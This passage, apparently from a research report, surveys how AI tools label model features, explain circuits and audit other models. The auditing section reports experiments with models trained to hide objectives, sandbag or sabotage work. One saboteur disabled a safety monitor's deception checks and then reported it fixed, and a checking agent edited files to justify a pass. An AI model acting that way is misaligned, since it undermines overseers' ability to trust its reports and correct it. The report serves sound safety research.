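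McCann measures how much uncertainty remains after someone reads a label. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that share label $a$, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

For these 722 features it comes to 2.85 bits, the same as choosing among about seven equally likely features. Detection can't reveal this problem because two features with the same label that are active on the same test passages get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

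The 82% figure may not apply to a typical dictionary. The labels came from a study of particular circuits, many of them involving grammar, so it is unsurprising that "plural nouns" came up so often. Some of the overlap is also between features in different layers or models, which a researcher could tell apart by location. McCann expects AI-written labels to overlap at least as much as the experts' three-word labels but did not test any, and Delphi's labels are often much longer than three words.

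A judge can also score well on a fuzzing test without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Because of how the software placed the marks, passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for AI judges that read the labels. The rule relied on knowing how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without that information was still right 90% of the time on 500 new features. Delphi's current code has a similar flaw, since it always marks the 25th token of an inactive passage.

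The judges don't seem to have relied on this flaw much. When Chen made the marks follow the same pattern in both kinds of passage, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but a Llama judge's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also found no evidence that such flaws put features in the wrong order, though the test was not very sensitive. A score of 84% means little by itself if a rule that ignores the label can get 97%, but comparisons between scores may still be valid.

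Labels for an untrained model's features can score well too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers and ran the usual pipeline. In the larger models, labels for the random networks' features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models' features. Chen reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with features that point in random directions.

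These labels may still be correct. A random network converts each word into its own pattern of activity, so one of its features can respond reliably to a single word, and a label naming that word will score well. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference. A high score is evidence that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature represents anything the model has learned.

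### Harder tests

Ordinary detection compares passages that activate a feature with random text, which makes the judge's task easy. Given the label "month names", the judge can reject nearly every random passage, even if the feature is active only for March. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead uses inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. The judge would then wrongly predict that a sentence about April activates the feature, which would show that the label is too broad.

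McCann's proposal, discrimination scoring, uses other features to find the difficult cases. For each feature $f$, it selects the $k$ features whose activity is most similar. For each of these neighbours $g$, the judge compares a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ with a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$. The score is

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

where $J(t)$ is the judge's estimate, from the label of $f$, of the chance that text $t$ activates $f$. A label that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5. McCann estimates that this would cost about 32 times as much as detection, but has not tried it on AI-written labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which some of the inactive passages are ones where a similar feature is active.

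Another approach is to write new text and run it through the model, so that the result is a measurement of the feature's activity and not a judge's prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that does this. It writes some sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right, and others that are close in meaning but should not. If $A$ is the share of the first group that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of the second group that don't, the score is

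$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

which is high only when both shares are high. On 100 features, the agent's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for those of an earlier agent. A language model still has to think of the near misses, so a label can pass because nobody tried the right counterexample.

Liu and colleagues' agent also describes how each feature affects the model's output, and how that effect relates to the inputs. One feature is active for text about tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For 71% of the 215 features with good descriptions of both input and output, the two had different meanings, so a label that describes only the inputs would leave out the effect on the output.

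An AI judge rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the agent's account of how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs, with 4 as the pass mark. Liu and colleagues had two people with interpretability experience rate 40 features without seeing the AI's scores. The AI's pass or fail verdicts matched one person's on 38 features (95%) and the other's on 37 (92.5%). With only 40 features, an observed rate of 92.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 97%. These ratings covered the input-output account, so the agreement doesn't validate the AI's score for the input label. A different AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the original judge's verdicts on the input-output account 80% of the time.

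### What it costs to label 16,384 features

The better of these tests use far more computing than the original pipeline. Liu and colleagues' agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, or more than 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The estimates below are for a dictionary of that size and use Paulo and colleagues' prices for Delphi, Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices for their agent, and Kim and colleagues' checking times.

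| Work on 16,384 features | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| People write every label, at an assumed five minutes each | 1,365 hours |
| Delphi writes every label | $3 |
| A judge scores every label by detection and fuzzing | $207 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent writes every label | $6,400 to $27,900 |
| People check every label quickly, at 45 to 65 seconds each | 205 to 295 hours |
| People check every label more carefully, at about two minutes each | 560 hours |

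The agent's labels still need checking, and they scored no better than Delphi's, which cost almost nothing. The agent does look cheap next to human labour. Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour, so 1,365 hours would cost about $95,600.

Suppose a person checks each Delphi label for two minutes and spends five minutes rewriting each one that fails. If 38% fail, the average is 2 + 0.38 × 5 = 3.9 minutes per label, and the whole dictionary takes about 1,065 hours instead of 1,365 by hand. The AI labels save 300 hours, or just over a fifth. At the 49% failure rate that Meng and colleagues found among features with a clear pattern, the saving falls to about a tenth. The five-minute figure is a guess, and a label that met all of Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria would probably take longer to write and to check.

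The agent costs an extra $0.39 to $1.70 per label, which would pay for 20 to 87 seconds of an expert's time at $70 an hour. Since each failure takes five minutes to rewrite, the agent would have to reduce the failure rate by 7 to 29 percentage points to pay for itself. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe cases where it corrected Delphi's mistakes, such as labelling a feature for television "on". Their average scores don't show an improvement that large, but the experts' more careful labels didn't score higher either.

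### When a rough label is enough

Few projects need 16,384 correct labels. A researcher looking for features related to deception can search the labels, open the twenty most promising features and read the passages that activate them. A wrong label wastes a minute or two of her time, and it doesn't matter if several features share a label. She may miss features whose labels don't mention deception, but she can find some of those by running deceptive text through the model and checking which features activate. Delphi's labels are good enough for this kind of search, and paying for an agent to improve all of them wouldn't be worthwhile.

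A safety claim that depends on a particular feature needs much better evidence. Suppose a developer wants to use a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm, or cites its inactivity as evidence that a model did not recognise a request as harmful. Even if the label perfectly describes the text that activates the feature, the feature could still be inactive for many other harmful requests.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new text resembling the passages that activate each feature, then tested whether the new text activated it too. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for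 passages that did activate it, so the failures were not due to poor imitations.

That is only about 6% of high-scoring features, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of their original sample, mostly features that were rarely active or that needed a longer passage. The rate among the excluded features could be higher. The developer of the "harmful requests" alarm would need to test the feature on many kinds of harmful request. If about 60 requests all activated the feature, that would be good evidence, by the rule for error-free samples in the previous section, that it misses fewer than 5% of requests like those.

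The developer should also try harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and look for other features that respond to the same thing, since one of them might have been active when this one was not. If the plan is to improve the model's behavior by suppressing the feature, someone has to suppress it and see how the output changes. A claim about how several features work together also needs evidence about the connections between them, which the circuit-explaining agents in the next section try to provide.

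## Can AI agents work out what the parts of a model do?

AI agents are better at guessing what a model's components do than at testing their guesses. In trials on small circuits, the stronger agents nearly always proposed a role that fitted what they had observed, but they then often designed an experiment that couldn't confirm it or wrote code that crashed. This makes checking slower, because a person who can't rely on the agent's experiment has to run a new one.

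The agents start with a circuit that software has already located. Most of its components are either attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, or MLPs, which process each position separately. A researcher tests a claim about a component by changing its output while the model runs and checking whether the final answer changes as it should if the claim is true.

### One component, step by step

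Khan and colleagues call their agent HYVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". They describe running it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the tiny model from the first section, which outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HYVE began with the first layer's MLP and wrote code to record its output for different letters. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from each other by at most 0.07. HYVE proposed that the MLP marks whether each token is an "x".

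This was only a correlation, since the rest of the model might not use the difference. HYVE therefore ran the model on a sequence containing an "x" and replaced the MLP's output at that position with its output for "c". If the hypothesis was right, the model should behave as if the "x" were not there. The normalised effect was 0.97, close to the full change predicted, and the reverse swap gave 0.99. HYVE accepted the hypothesis, which was correct.

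The attention head in the second layer is harder to describe. It averages the flags by attending equally to all the positions so far. Khan and colleagues marked one description as only partly correct because it had the head attending mainly to positions with an "x", which would make the model overestimate the fraction. They also marked down a plan to test this head by replacing its output with its average value. The model would get worse at the task whichever positions the head attended to, so the experiment would show that the head is needed, but not how it works.

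When an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, HYVE tries another, up to three per component. It is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. If all three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

### Scores on circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 circuits with 163 components whose roles are known. Each circuit began as a short program, which a compiler turned into a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The networks were then retrained for an earlier benchmark to make their weights look more natural, while keeping each step of the program in a known component.

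HYVE chose one of five role tags for each component and wrote a description of it. It also had to say what the whole circuit computes. Two AI judges scored the written answers, and the lower score counted. A description could earn full, half or no credit.

| Model | Role tag correct | Description quality (0 to 1) | Circuit's task identified | Code ran without error | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
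| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Self-hosted |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because many tags can be guessed from the component's type. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are tagged "mapper", meaning they transform the value at each position. Of the 43 attention heads, 32 are tagged "aggregator", meaning they summarise several positions. Tagging every MLP "mapper" and every head "aggregator", without examining the model, would be correct 64% of the time.

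An agent can also sometimes guess a circuit's task from the sample inputs and outputs that come with it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running the same Claude model. It identified 77% of the tasks, as many as HYVE did, but altered a component in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it named the task without loading the model. The description scores are therefore probably the best guide to whether an agent understands the components, and no model scored above 0.59.

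### Good guesses, weaker tests

Khan and colleagues looked closely at 17 components to find out where HYVE goes wrong. With GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the hypothesis followed fully from the agent's own observations for 16 of the 17. With Qwen, this was true for only seven, and the hypotheses often included details that the agent had no evidence for.

Two people then scored each planned experiment from 0 to 2 for how directly it tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. One weak plan was meant to test whether an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent planned to alter the MLP's output on spam words, switch off one neuron and see whether performance fell. These changes could show that the MLP matters, but not that it uses earlier words.

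GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but had the least success running them, because nearly half of its code failed. Many of the errors were ordinary ones, such as arrays of the wrong shape or misused library functions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments were less likely to settle the question. A researcher might do well to use GPT-5.4's plans and fix the code, since fixing code is usually easier than noticing that an experiment tests the wrong thing.

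Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE without testing, so it kept its first hypothesis for every component. The share of tasks it identified fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but by three points or less with the other two models. Description quality fell by at most 0.07. The agents would have got most of their correct answers on the first guess, but without a good test, nobody can tell which guesses are right.

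The evidence on single features is similar. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had an agent revise its feature labels after testing them, a revised label scored best for between 64% and 83% of features, depending on the model. These figures don't show a clear gain, because each original label was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would score best 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good.

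### A circuit in a real model

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta that learned arithmetic from ordinary training. They gave HYVE ten components of the model's circuit for adding three numbers. They included four that look important but can be removed with little or no effect on accuracy, to see whether the agent would notice. Three people rated HYVE's descriptions.

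| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, but here it did worst by far. It often treated a component as helping to produce the answer because the component's output resembled the answer. This is a mistake. For example, the output of the last layer's MLP points strongly towards the correct sum, but switching that MLP off only lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%. The test covered ten components from one circuit, so the models could easily rank differently on another circuit, but the result is a reason not to choose a model by its benchmark score.

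Claude did well partly because it revised its hypotheses. It first proposed that one attention head carries the third number to the position where the model writes its answer. Switching the head off made no difference, so Claude proposed instead that the head is a backup for two stronger heads. A further test supported this. In Khan and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy was 41% with the two stronger heads off and 12% with all three off. A person who checked Claude's answer by switching off only the backup head would have wrongly concluded that it does nothing.

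### Comparing agents with published explanations

Nobody knows for certain what the circuits in naturally trained models do, so researchers often compare an agent's explanation with one that experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six circuits with between 8 and 64 components each. The best known is the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

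Haklay and colleagues' agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each analysis of a component. For comparison, they gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and had it explain each component in a single pass. An AI judge, GPT-5, matched both sets of explanations to the published ones. Both systems did fairly well, but the agent had no consistent advantage. Haklay and colleagues think this result reflects how the systems were compared as much as it reflects the agent's ability.

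The published answer is sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary passages, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box. The original paper describes 40 of the circuit's heads as fetching the correct object. When they tested these heads on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object in fewer than half of them. A head can help to fetch an object while attending mostly to something else, but a single description probably doesn't fit all 40. An agent that described these heads more accurately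 than the original paper could lose marks.

Matching final answers also does not measure how the agent reached them. When the agent studied a head that picks out "Mary" in sentences like the one above, it wrote new sentences with companies in place of people. It concluded that the head works for human names but not for other entities. The single-pass system could not run such a test, but it could get the same score by describing the head's general role. The extra experiments are useful evidence for someone who has to check the explanation.

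Claude Opus 4.1 may also have learned the published answer in training. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in the "Mary" circuit and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit during its analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed that it knew about the circuit. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but still guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

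To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so the agent was not simply reciting the paper. Accuracy hardly changed below that level, but the agent may have been filling gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary" circuit out of their benchmark because of the risk that agents would rely on memory.

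### Checking by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. One part of a head determines which tokens it attends to (KQ), and another determines what it copies from them (OV). The test swaps each part separately and defines the distance between two heads as

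$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

The agent sorts heads into groups that it believes share a function. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's silhouette score is

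$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 when the head clearly belongs where the agent put it, and negative when it fits better elsewhere. Across five circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07. The groups in the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21.

The test only assesses the grouping, so an agent could correctly group the heads that copy names, describe them as detecting verbs, and get the same score as if it had described them correctly. It also covers only attention heads, not MLPs. The rank correlation between its scores and agreement with the published groups was 0.74 for one circuit but 0.03 for another. Its most practical use is to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs of an agent, which takes computing time but no human time.

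### Newer models and larger graphs

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents with stronger models released since these two studies, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark involves features rather than circuits. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in a Gemma 2 model. The agent writes test sentences, measures which features they activate and submits one feature as its answer.

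The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The agents' features were nearly as good at separating the concept from similar text (92.9 for the best agent, 98.9 for the experts), but much worse at making the model express the concept when turned up (31.5 against 57.8). Agents also misread their own results. Even Claude Opus 5, which came second overall across the 20 concepts, submitted a feature for Portuguese that had been more active on its English test sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

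Other researchers have automated a narrower part of the work, sorting the features in an attribution graph into groups with a shared meaning. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. GPT-5 mini did the grouping from feature labels for 3 to 61 cents.

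Patel and colleagues tried this on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Gemma 2 answers by first working out the state. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for this intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying the group raised it. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

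Suppressing almost any large group of features might disturb an answer, so a good experiment also needs a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each intervention with one on the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers. If the random features have the same effect, the result isn't evidence for the label.

The cheap grouping may be most useful for finding graphs to examine closely. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was, and checked the top ten themselves, finding two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model had written anything about water, apparently because it was about to name a river. The grouping would have cost roughly $30 to $60, and people only had to check ten graphs, though nobody knows how many interesting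 ones the filter missed.

### How long checking takes

No published study appears to have timed a person checking an agent's explanation of a single component. Khan and colleagues report only the cost of the AI, which was 21 to 91 cents per component for the three commercial models.

The closest measurements of checking time are for whole projects. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), three experts evaluated 30 interpretability projects, 20 of which had been carried out by AI agents. The experts followed a checklist, reran the code and tested whether the findings held in new settings. Evaluating a project took an average of 1.0 hour when an agent had replicated a known result, 2.3 hours when an agent had investigated an open question, and 3.35 hours when human researchers had done the work.

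As an invented example, suppose that explaining a component takes three hours by hand and checking an agent's explanation takes one. By the formula in the second section, the agent has to be right at least 33% of the time to break even. If a researcher could use only the fully correct descriptions from the Llama circuit, the expected time would be 1.6 hours with Claude, 2.2 hours with GPT-5.4 and 3.7 hours with Gemini. Now suppose the agent's experiment doesn't test its claim, and designing and running a better one brings the check to two and a half hours. The expected time with Claude then rises to 3.1 hours, slightly more than doing the work by hand.

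It is difficult to judge whether an experiment tests the claim. Khan and colleagues measured how well two people agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the raters compared a description with the known answer, kappa was at least 0.80. When they judged whether a planned experiment would test the hypothesis, it was 0.46 on one set of components and 0.37 on another. A researcher studying a new circuit has no known answer to compare with, so she has to judge the experiments, which the raters agreed on less.

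Bai and colleagues also built an agent to do the checking. It usually took under half an hour for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human one. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, and it reported 51 more. In one project, a report said the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the code calculated a key score from only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. When the agent could only read the projects and not run their code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

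Some of the 51 extra failures may not be real. The agent ran three times, and a project failed a checklist item if any one run failed it. The agent also interpreted parts of the checklist differently from the experts, especially on whether repeated code was redundant. In early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to those files.

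An agent like this could find broken code and mismatched numbers before an expert reviews a project. The expert would still be needed, because the agent missed 20 of the failures that people found. In one of these, a neuron's effect was reported as +0.13 across a whole set of multilingual tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone.

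## How well do AI systems find bad behaviour in other models?

AI auditors can quickly produce examples of bad behaviour that a person can confirm in minutes. But they miss many of the flaws that researchers plant to test them, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Automated audits therefore save a lot of time in finding problems, but much less in showing that there are none.

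### From a brief to a flagged transcript

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, illustrates how these audits work. A researcher writes a brief of a few sentences for an auditor model. One brief has the auditor play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target model goes along with the user's destructive plans. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's instructions and plays the user. If the target has tools, such as an email account, the auditor also makes up what they return, so no real email goes out. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

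An AI judge then scores the transcript on about forty kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Finally, a person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Without Petri, the researcher would have to write the fictional emails and documents, build the tools, run the model and read every transcript. Anthropic says testing one idea takes "only minutes" of hands-on work, though the reading time depends on how many transcripts the judge flags. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 briefs on 14 models. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 briefs.

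Petri searches broadly for anything worrying, while its companion tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through with the target model and scores each from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of scenarios that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues designed and ran tests of four behaviours on 16 models in only a few days.

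### Do judges agree with human readers?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for the next best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores. The few large disagreements involved technical jargon or borderline behaviour. Opus and Sonnet had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

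Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, checked judges on the narrower question of whether the target had said it suspected it was in a test. One person rated 65 transcripts from 1 to 10. The average score of two recent judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with those ratings and differed from them by about 1.5 points on average. GPT-5.4, scoring all the kinds of behaviour at once, had a correlation of only 0.16.

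The human rater could see the judges' scores and reasons while rating, which may have inflated the apparent agreement. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had no human ratings for the judge's overall "concerning" score, which a reader would probably use to decide which transcripts to open.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If a judge added two points to every score, the ranking would hardly change, but many more transcripts would pass a cut-off of 7. GPT-5.4 scored 2.8 points too low on average in the test above, so errors of this size do happen. A researcher who wants to know the false-alarm rate of her own audit has to read a sample of its transcripts.

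### How long it takes to read the flags

Suppose an audit produces 1,000 transcripts, and 2% of them contain bad behaviour. An AI judge flags 90% of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The researcher has 67 flagged transcripts to read, 18 real and 49 false alarms. At six minutes per transcript, she spends 6.7 hours reading, or about 22 minutes per real finding. Reading all 1,000 transcripts would take 100 hours, or five hours per real finding.

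In general, if $\pi$ is the share of transcripts that are bad, $s$ is the share of those that the judge catches, $f$ is the share of good transcripts that it wrongly flags and $t$ is the reading time per transcript, the reading time per real finding is

$$t\left(1+\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s}\right).$$

The table changes one number at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Audit of 1,000 transcripts | Flags | Real findings | Minutes of reading per real finding |
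|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 67 | 18 | 22 |
| Judge catches every bad transcript | 69 | 20 | 21 |
| Judge wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 28 | 18 | 9 |
| Only 0.2% of transcripts are bad | 52 | 1.8 | 172 |

Reducing false alarms saves far more reading time than catching the last few bad transcripts. The situation in the bottom row is a problem for auditing newer models, because as models behave better, real findings become rarer while the number of false alarms stays about the same. Reviewers then take longer to reach each finding unless the judge also improves.

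A researcher who only wants to know whether a model ever shows a particular bad behaviour can read the flags from the highest score down and stop at the first clear case.

### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by training a flaw into a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit weaknesses in how its training rewarded it.

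In 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. People still did better, but the comparison is rough because their three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of about 19% to 99%. The agents also had an advantage, since Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing them.

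Agents do better when a person tells them what to look for. Anthropic built another agent that writes a test for a behaviour the researcher names, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to make the same distinction for nine of ten behaviours, although they had planted the behaviours with written instructions instead of training. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. When Anthropic had an agent search broadly without naming a behaviour, the agent found seven of ten behaviours, and a person had to review many transcripts to reach that result.

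In a much larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to admit it. Their auditor, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

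The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best of 12 additional tools, which had a second model write a wide variety of inputs for the target, raised the rate to 58.0%. The average across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models. A stronger auditor would probably do better.

If a person needs half an hour to test each guess, checking the ten guesses from one run takes five hours. The formula for rare successes in the second section then gives about 14 hours of checking per flaw found with ordinary conversation, and just under nine with the best tool.

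Giving the auditor summaries of Petri transcripts made it slightly worse overall (30.9%). It caught models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it caught models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. After reading the summaries, the auditor questioned the target about a third as often as before. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which was not a planted behaviour. A person who starts from flagged transcripts could easily make the same mistake.

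### A person and an agent together

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the auditing method Anthropic relies on before releasing a model, in which an agent produces transcripts and a person reads some of them. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. The agent, Petri, generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 briefs. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs within the two-hour limit.

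The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored nearly all the incriminating transcripts correctly, but they barely changed the averages. If ten of 2,100 transcripts go from a score of 1 to 10, the average rises by only 0.04 points. The harmless versions also misbehaved erratically, and more often than released Claude models do, so such a small difference didn't stand out. The scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

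Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. At the invented rates above, reading every flag from 2,100 transcripts would have taken about 14 hours. Two hours were enough because a few clear examples settle whether a model is a saboteur. This is good evidence that a person adds a lot in little time, although it comes from one experienced auditor, five models and sabotage that was meant to be easy to see.

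### Confirming a failure and confirming safety

One of the saboteurs had the job of fixing a safety monitor that kept crashing. It edited the monitor to stop checking for signs of deception, then reported that the monitor was fixed. Anyone who can read code can confirm this in a few minutes, however unreliable the auditor that found it.

Rerunning the scenario can show whether the failure was a fluke, but one rerun may not be enough. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and the scores varied a lot for scenarios that brought out the behaviour only some of the time.

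A researcher can also change one detail of a scenario and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In Petri's pilot, several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by a fictional employer. Anthropic varied the scenario and found that the models sometimes tried to report the employer even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. This suggests that they were partly reacting to the way the story was set up.

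Bad behaviour is much harder to confirm when each instance looks like an honest mistake. A model that deliberately does slightly worse work may never produce an incriminating transcript, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another auditing game in which human teams could not identify deliberately underperforming models just by talking to them.

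When an audit finds nothing, no single transcript can confirm the result. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, the judge leaves 933 unflagged, and two of those are bad. If the researcher reads 100 of the 933 at random, which takes ten hours, she has only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two bad ones. Even if she read all 933, she would learn only how the model behaved in the conversations the auditor ran.

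Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw like those in AuditBench. An auditor that finds such flaws 35.5% of the time investigates once, and none of its guesses hold up. If she can always recognise a correct guess, the chance of a flaw is now

$$\frac{0.2\times(1-0.355)}{0.2\times(1-0.355)+0.8}\approx 14\%.$$

It would fall to about 10% with the best tool's 58.0% success rate, but only to 16% with the 22.2% rate for the hardest models.

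Repeating the audit helps less than this calculation suggests, because an auditor tends to miss the same things each time. In one set of AuditBench models, the auditor detected a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, eight with a tool based on sparse autoencoder features, and 14 or 15 with three other tools. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence when the audits use different tools and models. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the auditor model. They planted a tendency to become more and more cheerful, and the altered model scored about six points higher than the normal one with most auditors, but only one point higher with GPT-5.

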